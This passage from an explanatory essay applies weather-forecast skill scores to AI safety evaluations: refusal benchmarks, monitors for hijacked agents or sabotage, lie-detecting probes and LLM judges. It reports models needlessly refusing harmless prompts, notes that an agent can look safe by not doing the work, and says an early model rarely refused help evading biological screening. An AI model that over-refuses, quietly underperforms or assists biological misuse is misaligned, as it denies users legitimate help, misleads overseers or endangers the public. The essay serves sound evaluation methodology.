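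*XSTest* (2023) tests models on safe prompts that they ought to answer and counts needless refusals, which it calls "exaggerated safety". Meta's Llama 2 had a serious problem with these refusals. Removing the standing instructions that came with the model reduced the problem but did not come close to eliminating it. The paper attributes the refusals to models being too sensitive to particular words. For example, a question about how to kill a frozen computer program contains the word "kill", which also appears in questions about murder.

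With an added instruction to be safe, models gave fewer unsafe answers but refused more of the safe prompts. A test with only harmful requests would have shown only the improvement.

SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, examined OpenAI's latest flagship model before its release in November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading screening when OpenAI had switched off the separate classifiers that normally guard against biological misuse. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. That is clearly a better result on these requests, but a model that refused all questions about biology would also have scored 100%. Judging the fix properly therefore also requires the refusal rate on harmless biology questions.

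Tests of an agent's conduct have the same weakness. A model that gave up at the first error message would have scored a perfect 0% on OpenAI's test of whether a model looks for a way around a barrier. In September 2026, OpenAI added a caution to GPT-6 Astra's system card that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". One reason to agree is that a model can avoid failures by not doing the work. Reporting how many tasks it completed would help to rule this out.

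### Publishing the baselines

The simplest remedy is to publish every result alongside the scores of the best constant system, which always gives the same answer, and the best random system. Readers can then see how much of a score requires no skill.

On yes-or-no questions, the better constant system is at least as accurate, on average, as any random one. A random system mixes the two answers, so its expected accuracy lies between those of the two constant systems. Comparing a system only with chance can therefore overstate its skill. For example, Finley's tornado forecasts were more accurate than random forecasts but less accurate than always forecasting no tornado.

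A reader with a baseline can rescale any score:

(score − baseline)/(perfect score − baseline)

The result is 0 for a system no better than the baseline and 1 for a perfect one. If the baseline is a random forecaster, the result equals the corrected accuracy Doolittle published in 1888. Finley gets −0.86 when the baseline is the ignoramus, because he made 95 errors and the ignoramus would have made 51.

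The formula is undefined for a test that contains only harmful requests. The best constant system, which refuses every request, gets a perfect score, so the denominator is zero. The test must include harmless requests too, or no model can show skill on it.

Few benchmark makers publish the constant baseline. The checklist from Zhu and colleagues includes reporting the results of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. Only GAIA, a test of general assistants, met this item among the ten benchmarks, by reporting the results of a plain search engine. Six of the ten had human results for comparison, including Cybench, which measures hacking skills and the risks they bring. AI companies and researchers were using these benchmarks in 2024 and early 2025, and practice may have improved since.

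Some analysts now correct for chance themselves. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* corrects the scores from dozens of benchmarks this way before combining them to estimate how long a task the model can manage without writing out its reasoning.

### How good is 60%?

The correction matters most when scores are close to the baseline. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. A model wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. The model being tested must pick the proposal that researcher preferred. It is given each pair in both orders and its score is averaged over the two orders, so a system that always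 picks the first proposal gets exactly 50%.

The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree 77% of the time. Rescaled, these figures look rather different:

| Result | Score | Baseline | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley's forecasts | 96.6% | 98.2% (always "no tornado") | −0.86 |
| GPT-4o agent, tau-bench airline tasks | 35% | 38% (do nothing) | −0.05 |
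| Fable 5 on TASTE | 60% | 50% (always pick the first) | 0.20 |
| Human researchers on TASTE | 77% | 50% (always pick the first) | 0.54 |

Fable 5 is a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement, and the researchers are about halfway, at 77%. A more common measure of the researchers' agreement, which works for only 50 of the pairs, gives 83%, or 0.66 on a scale where chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1. If 77% is a realistic ceiling, Fable 5 has covered 10 of the 27 points between chance and that ceiling, a little over a third.

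Even the fifth is uncertain. Coin-flip scores on 92 pairs typically vary by about five points either side of 50%. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, which scored from about 41% to 60%, and only Fable 5 scored narrowly outside the range they expected from chance. But if 19 people each flipped a coin for every pair, the best of them would score about 60% on average. When evaluators test many systems and highlight the best one, the fair baseline is the best score from the same number of random guessers.

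Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 was not just lucky. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it did more reasoning. It also got 69% on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. That implies it got only about 4 of the other 18 pairs right, in which both proposals answered the same question. The researchers think models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question, which the human raters were told not to focus on. When the researchers hid the question, models did 17 points better on those 18 pairs.

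Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on TASTE, although Baig and colleagues point out that both are among the leaders on general benchmarks for agents. These scores don't show that the models have no judgement about research, because TASTE measures agreement with a small group of people who had limited time. A LessWrong commenter calculated that the raters spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured results instead of opinions. A model designs a series of experiments on an AI research problem, a separate coding agent runs them, and the score depends on how much computing the model needs to match the best human expert's result. The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

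## Scores that give guessing no credit, and the quarrel over them

The choice of baseline can decide whether a forecaster appears skilled. Finley beat random guessing but lost to a constant "no tornado" forecast. In 1992 the meteorologists Lev Gandin and Allan Murphy proposed avoiding this problem by using only what they called equitable scores, on which every kind of guessing does equally well on average.

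Jolliffe and Stephenson point out in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that a measure from 1975 already relied on the idea that all unskilled ways of forecasting should get the same score. They argue that these methods are equally unskilled, so it would be odd to score them differently. The idea suits yes-or-no forecasts best, because for probability forecasts it conflicts with rewarding people for stating what they believe.

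### Gandin and Murphy's requirements

Gandin and Murphy required two things of an equitable score:

1. All random forecasters, however often they warn, and all forecasters who always say the same thing have the same expected score, which is usually zero.
2. The score is linear. It adds up points for each hit, false alarm, miss and correct negative, and divides the total by the number of forecasts. The points may depend on the base rate but not on anything the forecaster does.

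Hogan and colleagues argue that guessers' scores matter even when the aim is only to rank real forecasters, because a score that gives some guessers higher marks than others will sometimes rank a skilled forecaster below a random one. They consider two guessers, one who warns 10% of the time and one who warns 90%, and a third forecaster who warns as rarely as the first but has some skill.

To put numbers on it, suppose hail falls on 100 days out of 1,000. The skilled forecaster warns on 100 days and gets 17 hits, where guessing would get about 10. The rows for the guessers show their average counts:

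| | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Threat score | Peirce score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser who warns on 10% of days | 10 | 90 | 90 | 0.053 | 0 |
| Skilled forecaster | 17 | 83 | 83 | 0.093 | 0.078 |
| Guesser who warns on 90% of days | 90 | 810 | 10 | 0.099 | 0 |

The threat score ranks the skilled forecaster below someone who warns at random on nine days in ten, so the forecaster could score higher by ignoring the weather maps and warning at random just as often. The Peirce score ranks the skilled forecaster above both guessers.

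Guessers average zero on the Peirce score, which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. Someone who warns at random on a fraction q of days will, on average, warn before a fraction q of the hailstorms and on a fraction q of the days without hail. Both expected rates are therefore q, for any number of days. Constant forecasters also score zero, because their two rates are both 1 or both 0. An AI model that refuses every request would therefore score zero too, as long as the test included some harmless requests.

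### Why only the Peirce score meets both requirements

Gandin and Murphy showed that their two requirements together leave only one score, apart from changes of scale. The proof takes a few lines. Suppose a score gives w points for a hit, x for a false alarm, y for a miss and z for a correct negative:

score = (wa + xb + yc + zd)/n

Let p be the base rate. Someone who always warns has only hits and false alarms, and someone who never warns has only misses and correct negatives. Both must get zero. Setting the score of a perfect forecaster at 1 gives a third equation:

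always warning: pw + (1 − p)x = 0

never warning: py + (1 − p)z = 0

perfect forecasts: pw + (1 − p)z = 1

There are four unknowns and only three equations, but the remaining freedom makes no difference. The weather fixes the number of events and non-events, so one can add points for every event and take the same total away from the non-events without changing anyone's score. This makes it possible to set z to zero. Then y is zero, w is 1/p and x is −1/(1 − p), and the score becomes

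a/(a + c) − b/(b + d),

which is Peirce's formula. Random forecasters also get zero, because on average their results are a mixture of those of the two constant forecasters.

Gandin and Murphy chose a different but equivalent set of points, in which each error loses one point, a hit earns (1 − p)/p points and a correct negative earns p/(1 − p). In the hail example from the start, with a base rate of 2%, a hit earns 49 points and a correct negative 1/49 of a point. The service had 16 hits, 49 false alarms, 4 misses and 931 correct negatives, so its score is (784 − 49 − 4 + 19)/1,000, or 0.75. Its Peirce score, 0.80 − 0.05, is also 0.75.

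When points depend on the base rate, one more event in a small sample can change them a lot. A hit is worth 999 points if one event occurs in 1,000 cases, but 499 if two occur. In a presentation on the US National Weather Service's use of Gandin and Murphy's method, Kluepfel describes scores from small samples as volatile and mentions that the service added a "delta value" to deal with this.

### The "equitable threat score" is not equitable

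Gilbert's corrected ratio of 1884 has been known since the early 1990s as the equitable threat score. According to a reviewer whom Hogan and colleagues cite, Fedor Mesinger introduced that name at the US National Meteorological Center in 1991, after a seminar by Gandin but before Gandin and Murphy published their full definition. Unlike the plain threat score, the ratio gives zero to both constant forecasters, but it gives random forecasters slightly more than zero.

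Hogan and colleagues demonstrate this with only four forecasts. Suppose hail falls on two days out of four, and a guesser picks two days at random for warnings. There are three possible results:

| Hits | Probability | Gilbert's corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/6 | 1 |
| 1 | 4/6 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/6 | −1/3 |

The guesser is as likely to be lucky as unlucky, but gains a full point when lucky and loses only a third of a point when unlucky, so the average score is 1/9. People had mistakenly calculated the score of the average table, which has one hit, and got zero. For a linear score, this gives the same answer as averaging the scores of all the possible tables, but Gilbert's ratio is not linear.

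In practice, the error is too small to require recalculating old results. It falls below 0.01 with more than about 30 forecasts, and it is 0.0001 for a random forecaster with Finley's numbers. Hogan and colleagues sensibly recommend going back to the name "Gilbert skill score".

The same flaw, a nonzero expected score for guessing when there are too few forecasts, is serious in two scores that researchers proposed partly because they stay informative when events are rare. One is the odds ratio skill score, (ad − bc)/(ad + bc), where a is the number of hits, b false alarms, c misses and d correct negatives. The other is the symmetric extreme dependency score, which uses logarithms. If events occur on 2% of occasions, someone who guesses at random and warns 2% of the time has an expected score of about −0.5 on each over 1,000 forecasts. It takes more than 25,000 forecasts to bring that expected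 score within 0.01 of zero.

This happens because guesses rarely hit a rare event. A guesser who issues 20 warnings when there are 20 events in 1,000 cases averages only 0.4 hits, and gets none about two times in three. Both scores are then −1, the lowest possible value. A single hit raises the odds ratio skill score to 0.45, but hits are too infrequent to offset the scores of −1.

These numbers are ordinary for AI safety evaluation, where a test might contain 1,000 runs, 20 of them bad. An evaluator who took zero to mean "no skill" would conclude that a random detector was much worse than chance, and a detector with a little real skill could also average below zero. Hogan and colleagues' rule of thumb is to treat these two scores as equitable only if guessing would produce about ten hits or more, and in Finley's case it would have produced 1.8.

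No one disputes that Finley had some skill, though the choice of score affects how much he appears to have had. He scored 0.957 on the odds ratio skill score, while a guesser who warned as often would average −0.14. Hogan and colleagues calculate that the probability of doing as well as Finley by chance is about 6 in 10²⁹. This probability is the same for every score, because once the numbers of warnings and tornadoes are fixed, more hits always mean a better score.

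### The case for dropping linearity

Hogan and colleagues argue that equitability should require only that all guessers get the same expected score. They suspect that Gandin and Murphy added linearity mainly to make the algebra manageable.

Linear scores help researchers measure how quickly weather forecasts lose skill at longer ranges, because the same improvement earns the same number of points whether the forecaster is nearly perfect or nearly random. When some of the same researchers estimated the "half-life" of forecasts in earlier work, the odds ratio skill score made it misleadingly long. But linear scores approach zero or some other constant as events get rarer, so they become less informative about the forecaster.

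Without the linearity requirement, an evaluator can make almost any score equitable by rescaling it, like the benchmark results above, so that a perfect forecaster gets 1 and guessers who warn as often as the forecaster being scored get 0 on average. In the four-day example, the possible scores of 1, 0 and −1/3 become 1, −1/8 and −1/2, and the guessers' average becomes zero. Oddly, a guesser with exactly the expected number of hits gets −1/8. For Finley, the adjustment raises the symmetric extreme dependency score from 0.593 to 0.646 and leaves Gilbert's ratio at 0.216.

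Dropping linearity also lets the Heidke score back in. Guessers average zero on it however few forecasts there are, but the value of each hit depends on how often the forecaster warns, which Gandin and Murphy did not allow. EUMeTrain's *Contingency table scoring for more than two forecast categories* describes both the Heidke and the Peirce score as measuring improvement over random forecasts, and traces the whole difference to how their denominators estimate chance. If q is the share of occasions with a warning, the two are related by

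Heidke = Peirce × 2p(1 − p)/(p + q − 2pq).

The multiplier is 1 when there are as many warnings as events. When events are rare, it falls as the number of warnings rises above the number of events. For Finley, who warned about twice as often as tornadoes occurred, it is 0.68, which turns his Peirce score of 0.523 into a Heidke score of 0.355. For the invented rival who issued 500 warnings and caught 45 of the 51 tornadoes, it is 0.19, which turns a Peirce score of 0.717 into a Heidke score of 0.13. Finley and the rival both beat every guesser on both scores, so we can't use equitability to decide which was better.

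### The objection to the Peirce score

The severe-storm researchers Doswell, Davies-Jones and Keller had raised the main objection to the Peirce score in 1990. When an event is rare, correct negatives make up nearly all of the denominator of the false-alarm rate, b/(b + d). The rate is then close to zero for any reasonable forecaster, and the Peirce score nearly equals the hit rate. They preferred the Heidke score. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a worked example from an Australian weather research centre, makes the same point about Finley's forecasts, which had a hit rate of 0.549 and a Peirce score of 0.523.

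Baldwin and Kain studied the effect with circles on a map in *Sensitivity of Several Performance Measures to Displacement Error, Bias, and Event Frequency* (2006). One circle, covering about 3% of the map, is the area where the event happens, and another is the forecast. If the forecast circle is the right size but its centre is off by one radius, it covers 39% of the event area and has a Peirce score of 0.37.

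If the forecaster now keeps the same centre and doubles the radius, the forecast circle covers the whole event, but three-quarters of the warned area is a false alarm. The Peirce score rises to 0.90, and the Heidke score stays at 0.37. The forecaster has learned nothing new about where the event will be, so the higher Peirce score is hard to see as an increase in skill. The larger circle could still be a more useful forecast if people mind missed events far more than false alarms.

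AI detectors can show an equally large gap between their Peirce and Heidke scores. The publicly released monitor for hijacked agents has a Peirce score of 0.63. If attackers hijacked 2% of runs, most of its alarms would be false and its Heidke score would be only 0.10. Many machine-learning researchers report balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate and the share of non-events left unflagged. This is the Peirce score rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with guessers at 0.5. The monitor's balanced accuracy of 81% sounds good, but users can't tell from it how many false alarms they would face.

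According to Baldwin and Kain, Marzban examined more than a dozen measures in 1998 and found that none, including the Peirce score, was equitable for rare events under realistic conditions. But Marzban used "equitable" to mean that a score is at its best when the forecaster issues as many warnings as there are events. Hogan and colleagues regard this as a legitimate property to study, but one that is different from equitability and should have another name.

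The Peirce score lacks Marzban's property. An extra warning raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is above the base rate. Tornadoes occurred on 1.8% of Finley's occasions, so he could have improved his expected Peirce score by warning whenever he thought the chance was at least 2%. He would probably then have issued far more warnings than there were tornadoes, of which there were 51. Whether this is a fault depends on what the warnings are for, and the best number of warnings need not equal the number of events.

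### The infallible forecaster and the two djinns

Ebert and Milne argue that a measure of skill in forecasting rare, severe events should correct for chance, judge forecasts against the weather rather than the reverse, and count misses as worse than false alarms. They conclude that the Peirce score is the only one in the literature that meets all three conditions.

Correcting for chance excludes accuracy, F1 and the threat score. The Heidke, Peirce and Clayton scores all pass.

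Ebert and Milne explain the condition about judging forecasts against the weather with Peirce's infallible forecaster and Doolittle's two djinns, one obeying the forecasts and the other acting at random. Each story contains a different idea of a perfect record, and for Finley's trial the two look like this:

| | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Correct negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finley's actual record | 28 | 72 | 23 | 2,680 |
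| The infallible forecaster | 51 | 0 | 0 | 2,752 |
| The obedient djinn | 100 | 0 | 0 | 2,703 |

The infallible forecaster keeps the 51 tornadoes and changes the warnings to match, while the djinn keeps the 100 warnings and changes the weather to match, with 49 more tornadoes. Peirce's measure compares Finley with the forecaster, and Clayton's compares him with the djinn. Philosophers call this difference "direction of fit". Ebert and Milne reject Clayton's measure because it has the wrong direction of fit for a forecaster. They also reject precision, and F1 along with it, because precision takes the warnings as given and measures how well the weather matched them.

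They object that the Heidke score mixes the two. It sets the perfect record at 2,803 correct forecasts out of 2,803, but corrects for chance as if the perfect forecaster had issued Finley's 100 warnings. With only 51 tornadoes, at least 49 of 100 warnings must be false alarms, so a forecaster who warned 100 times could score no more than 0.67.

Criminologists who predict juvenile delinquency use a version called relative improvement over chance, which removes this ceiling. It compares forecasters with the best result possible for someone who warns equally often, and Finley gets 0.53. Ebert and Milne, who call forecasting "a scientific activity, not a handicap sport", dislike it because a forecaster with no misses gets a perfect score no matter how many false alarms there are.

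The argument works well against using Clayton's measure to measure skill. It is weaker against the Heidke score, which can also be coherently interpreted as the share of a guesser's errors that the forecaster avoids, an interpretation Ebert and Milne accept. Precision also still matters to someone who has just received a warning, regardless of direction of fit.

### Forecasts A and B

Ebert and Milne support their condition about misses with two invented forecasters, who have the same number of correct forecasts and the same number of errors. Ebert and Milne give these counts, from which the scores follow:

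| | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 5 | 5 |
| False alarms | 5 | 1 |
| Misses | 1 | 5 |
| Correct negatives | 500 | 500 |
| Accuracy | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Peirce score | 0.823 | 0.498 |
| Heidke score | 0.619 | 0.619 |
| Clayton score | 0.498 | 0.823 |

If the event is an avalanche, most people would prefer A, which missed one, to B, which missed five. The Peirce score also ranks A first, while the Clayton score ranks B first and the Heidke score ranks them equal. Ebert and Milne take this as evidence for the Peirce score.

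But A faced six avalanches and B faced ten, so their winters differed as well as their patterns of errors. By Ebert and Milne's reasoning about direction of fit, a fair comparison should hold the weather fixed. Suppose a third forecaster, C, faced the same ten avalanches as B and made six errors of A's kind, with one miss and five false alarms. C would have 9 hits and 496 correct negatives, and accuracy would still be 98.8%. The Peirce score would be 0.890 for C and 0.498 for B, and the Heidke score would be 0.744 and 0.619.

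So on the same weather, the Heidke score also favours the forecaster with fewer misses. Ebert and Milne concede a similar point, that the Heidke score gives forecasters "the right incentive", because an extra miss lowers it by more than an extra false alarm does when events are rare. The two scores differ in how much more they penalise a miss than a false alarm.

### Does rarity match the cost of a miss?

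The difference is large. Starting from Finley's record, one can turn a single hit into a miss, or a single correct negative into a false alarm, and see how far each score drops:

| | Drop from one more miss | Drop from one more false alarm | False alarms equal to one miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peirce score | 0.0196 | 0.0004 | 54 |
| Heidke score | 0.0111 | 0.0026 | 4 |

The 54 is the number of occasions without a tornado divided by the number with one, 2,752/51. It follows from the requirement that guessing earn nothing. Random warnings in Finley's trial would have produced about 54 false alarms for every hit, so guessers average zero on a linear score only if one hit offsets 54 false alarms. Ebert and Milne describe this weighting as a principled way to make misses count for more, but the 54 doesn't depend on how much damage a tornado does or how much trouble a false warning causes.

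Ebert and Milne's case study uses avalanche data from Switzerland and Scotland. The forecasting method finds the past days most like today and predicts an avalanche if at least k of them had one, so a lower k means more warnings. The Peirce score is highest at k = 2 for the Swiss data and k = 3 for the Scottish data, while the Heidke score is highest at k = 3 and k = 5, respectively. Ebert and Milne recommend the lower values, though they accept that the Peirce score encourages more overforecasting. In the Swiss data, at least 70% of the avalanche predictions were wrong whatever the value of k.

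Avalanches happened on 7% of the days in the Swiss data and 20% in the Scottish data. The Peirce score therefore treats a missed avalanche as equal to about 13 false alarms in Switzerland and 4 in Scotland. The true ratio depends on how many people use the slope or road and what it costs to close it. The base rate doesn't measure either, so it would be a coincidence if missing an avalanche, relative to a needless closure, really were three times worse in Switzerland than in Scotland.

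Ebert and Milne recognise part of the problem, noting that the Peirce score's weighting by rarity would become a liability for severe but very common events, because the score would then penalise false alarms more than misses. The same reasoning applies to rare events that do little harm, where the score would encourage many pointless warnings. Severe events are often rare, so weighting by rarity will often shift the score in the right direction, but the size of the weights can be wrong by any amount. CAWCR rightly says that deliberately overforecasting a rare event may be justified when a miss would have serious consequences.

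Ebert and Milne distinguish the quality of forecasts from their usefulness, and one could reply that the Peirce score measures only quality. But then the seriousness of misses can't be a reason for choosing it, because seriousness depends on what happens to the people who rely on the forecast. The remaining reasons are its equal treatment of guessers and its direction of fit. The Heidke score also treats guessers equally, and it reacts far more strongly to false alarms.

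The weather fixes the base rate, so the forecaster determines only two things in the two-by-two table, and no single score can convey both. Hogan and colleagues therefore advise reporting any skill score together with a measure of how often the forecaster warns compared with how often the event happens. This would expose both the forecaster with the oversized circle and the monitor that flags more than a fifth of harmless runs. For probability forecasts, *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2023) goes further and compares performance across the thresholds at which users would act.

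Weighting by rarity has an especially odd result for AI detectors, because evaluators choose how many bad cases to put in a test. An undetected act of sabotage does the same harm however many they include, but a miss lowers the Peirce score as much as one false alarm if half the runs are bad, and as much as 9,999 false alarms if one run in 10,000 is bad.

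## What changes when the test set has more bad cases than the world

Real misbehaviour is so rare that evaluators testing a detector usually have to collect or stage bad cases, so their test sets contain a much larger share of them than ordinary use does. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts for training probes to recognise when a model states something it believes to be false. Exactly half of the transcripts contain such a falsehood. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that only about 0.01% of messages in real ChatGPT traffic show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some measures of a detector's performance mean the same thing at both base rates, but others change greatly.

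### Base-rate independence

Meteorologists call a score base-rate independent if it depends only on the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. *Extremal Dependence Indices* (Ferro and Stephenson, 2011) argues for this property on the grounds that forecasters have no control over how many events and non-events occur, so those numbers should not affect judgements of their skill.

The definition follows from treating the two columns of the two-by-two table as separate samples. Collecting more events adds hits and misses but, on average, doesn't change the share of events that were hits. Collecting more non-events likewise doesn't change the false-alarm rate. These two rates and the numbers of events and non-events determine the whole table, so a score that doesn't depend on those numbers must depend only on the rates. Ferro and Stephenson compare this to medical screening, where a test's chance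 of detecting a disease in someone who has it stays the same however many people catch it.

They illustrate the idea with three invented sets of 1,000 forecasts. The precision and the Peirce score below follow from their counts:

| | First period | Second period, same forecasting system | Second period, system that warns more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Hits | 55 | 165 | 195 |
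| False alarms | 45 | 35 | 105 |
| Misses | 45 | 135 | 105 |
| Correct negatives | 855 | 665 | 595 |
| Hit rate | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Precision | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Peirce score | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Precision rises from 0.55 in the first column to 0.83 in the second only because events became more common. The Peirce score correctly stays the same. It also stays the same in the third column, where the system has changed, because the extra hits and false alarms cancel out. So a change in a score that doesn't depend on the base rate is a sign that skill has changed, but the system can change without changing the score.

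Ferro and Stephenson add the condition that the events in the sample must be typical of the events of interest, and the non-events typical of the non-events of interest. When forecasters move from summer to winter, different physical processes may dominate, and the hit rate may change along with the base rate. AI evaluators face the same problem when they stage bad cases. Making half the test cases lies does not in itself distort the hit rate, but the hit rate will be misleading if staged lies are easier to detect than real ones.

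### One detector at three base rates

Take a detector with a hit rate of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01, and suppose that both rates hold everywhere. These are its average results on a million runs:

| | Half of runs bad | 1% bad | 0.01% bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs caught | 475,000 | 9,500 | 95 |
| Bad runs missed | 25,000 | 500 | 5 |
| False alarms | 5,000 | 9,900 | 9,999 |
| Precision | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.009 |
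| F1 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Peirce score | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

A precision of 0.99 on the balanced test gives no hint that more than 99% of alarms would be false at the lowest base rate. But the precision of 0.009 makes the detector look worse than it is. An alarm raises the chance that a run is bad from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 106, which is a lot of information. In general,

odds after an alarm = odds before × hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate,

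so each alarm from this detector multiplies the odds by 95.

F1 falls along with precision. The detector still catches 95% of bad runs, but a reader who saw only its final F1 of 0.02 could think it had stopped working. A detector that never raised a false alarm but caught only 1% of bad runs would also have an F1 of 0.02.

The Peirce score barely reflects the reviewers' workload. At the lowest base rate, reviewers would have to read 10,094 flagged runs to find 95 bad ones. For half of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,500. Reviewers would then have only about 190 runs to read, but the Peirce score would rise only from 0.94 to 0.95.

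Evaluators can avoid most of these problems by publishing the hit rate and the false-alarm rate separately. Anyone can then work out the precision for a base rate p:

precision = p × hit rate ÷ [p × hit rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate].

The Peirce score alone is not enough to tell how many false alarms a detector will raise. A detector with a hit rate of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01 scores 0.94. A detector with a hit rate of 0.99 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05 has the same score but raises five times as many false alarms.

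### Estimating how common a behaviour is

Companies also use detectors to estimate base rates, and false alarms inflate the estimates, as they did with the hail warnings. If 0.07% of users show signs of a problem, a detector with a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.5% will flag about 0.56% of all users, about eight times the true rate.

Rearranging the earlier formula for the share flagged gives the standard correction:

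base rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (hit rate − false-alarm rate).

The corrected rate here is (0.5627% − 0.5%) ÷ 0.895, or 0.07%, where the denominator is the Peirce score. Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it when a language model grades other models' answers. The paper estimates the judge's hit rate and false alarm rate from cases that people have also labelled, and derives a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in those rates.

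For rare behaviour, that uncertainty can be very large. If an analyst believed the detector's false-alarm rate was 0.5% but it was really 0.45%, the corrected estimate would be 0.014%. If it was really 0.55%, the estimate would be 0.126%. An error of 0.05 percentage points in the false-alarm rate can therefore cut the estimate to a fifth of its correct value or nearly double it.

Under Lee and colleagues' variance formula, hand-labelling 10,000 harmless users would still leave the estimate with a standard error of 0.08 percentage points from uncertainty about the false-alarm rate alone, which is larger than the true rate being estimated. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true rate would take about 1.3 million labelled harmless users. The best division of a labelling budget would be roughly 335 harmless users for every affected one, so a half-and-half test set is a poor design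 for estimating the rate.

There is a much cheaper way if people can check the alarms themselves. The share flagged multiplied by the precision is the share of users correctly flagged, so

base rate = share flagged × precision ÷ hit rate.

In this example the precision is 11%. Checking 1,000 randomly chosen alarms would measure it to within about one percentage point. If the hit rate were known, this would give an estimate of the base rate with a standard error below a tenth of its value. Precision is useful here because it comes from the same traffic as the count, although it is a bad way to compare detectors across test sets.

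To make either correction, readers need figures like those OpenAI published in October 2025. OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. In a footnote, OpenAI explains the trade-off between precision and recall and adds that for a disease affecting one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

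OpenAI therefore understood the problem, but its announcement gives no values for precision, the hit rate or the false-alarm rate. It is also unclear whether the percentages are raw counts or corrected estimates. If 0.07% is a raw count, the false-alarm rate can't be much above 0.07%, because false alarms alone would then exceed the total. That rules out the 0.5% used in the example, but the share of users affected could still vary widely. With a hit rate of 0.9, it would be 0.02% if the false-alarm rate were 0.05%, and 0.08% if there were no false alarms. OpenAI called its estimates initial and warned that they might change materially.

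### Comparing models with the same judge

False alarms do less damage in comparisons. Suppose one judge grades two models, and its hit rate and false-alarm rate are the same for both. Subtracting one share flagged from the other gives

difference in share flagged = Peirce score × true difference.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) use this in *Balanced Accuracy* to argue that evaluators should choose judges by the Peirce score or its rescaled version, balanced accuracy. A judge with a Peirce score of 0.5 measures every difference between models as half its true size, and one with a score of zero cannot detect any difference.

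The researchers, most of them at Meta, describe two judges that graded the same 1,000 responses, 8.3% of which broke a safety rule:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Precision | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Peirce score | 0.61 | 0.49 |

Accuracy, precision and F1 all favour B. Collot and colleagues consider A the better judge because it preserves more of any difference between models.

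Their argument leaves out random variation in the number of flags, which is larger for a judge that raises many false alarms. For a behaviour found in 1% of responses, A would flag about 15% of responses and B about 8%. Dividing each Peirce score by the standard deviation of a single verdict gives 1.71 for A and 1.81 for B, so B could detect a small difference between models with about 10% fewer responses than A. At the test's base rate of 8.3%, the two judges are almost equal. A low false-alarm rate therefore matters more for rare behaviours than the Peirce score indicates, even if the only aim is to compare models.

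Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices between judges. Choosing by balanced accuracy identified the judge that ranked models best 75% of the time, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. This is good evidence against F1 for common behaviours. It is weaker evidence about very rare behaviours and judges with low false-alarm rates, because the true rates in the simulation ran from 1% to 50% and the judges' false-alarm rates ranged from 0% to 100%.

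A more serious problem arises if the judge's error rates differ between the models, a limitation Collot and colleagues acknowledge. Fiedler (2026) tested this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but when Mistral Large judged their answers, its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The standard correction, applied with the same error rates for both models, put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero.

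The correction made the result worse because the judge, Mistral Large, had a Peirce score of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Dividing by a small score magnifies any mistake in the assumed error rates. Estimating the rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but gave an interval from −64 to +53 points. A different method, which starts from the hand-labelled answers for each model and uses the judge only to refine the estimate, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 15 points. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's Peirce score for each model before trusting any correction, and making weaker claims when the scores are low or far apart.

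### Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate

Researchers who build probes often set the threshold so that the false-alarm rate is 1% and then report the recall, or hit rate. This recall equals the Peirce score plus 0.01, so it does not depend on the base rate, and random guessing scores only 1%.

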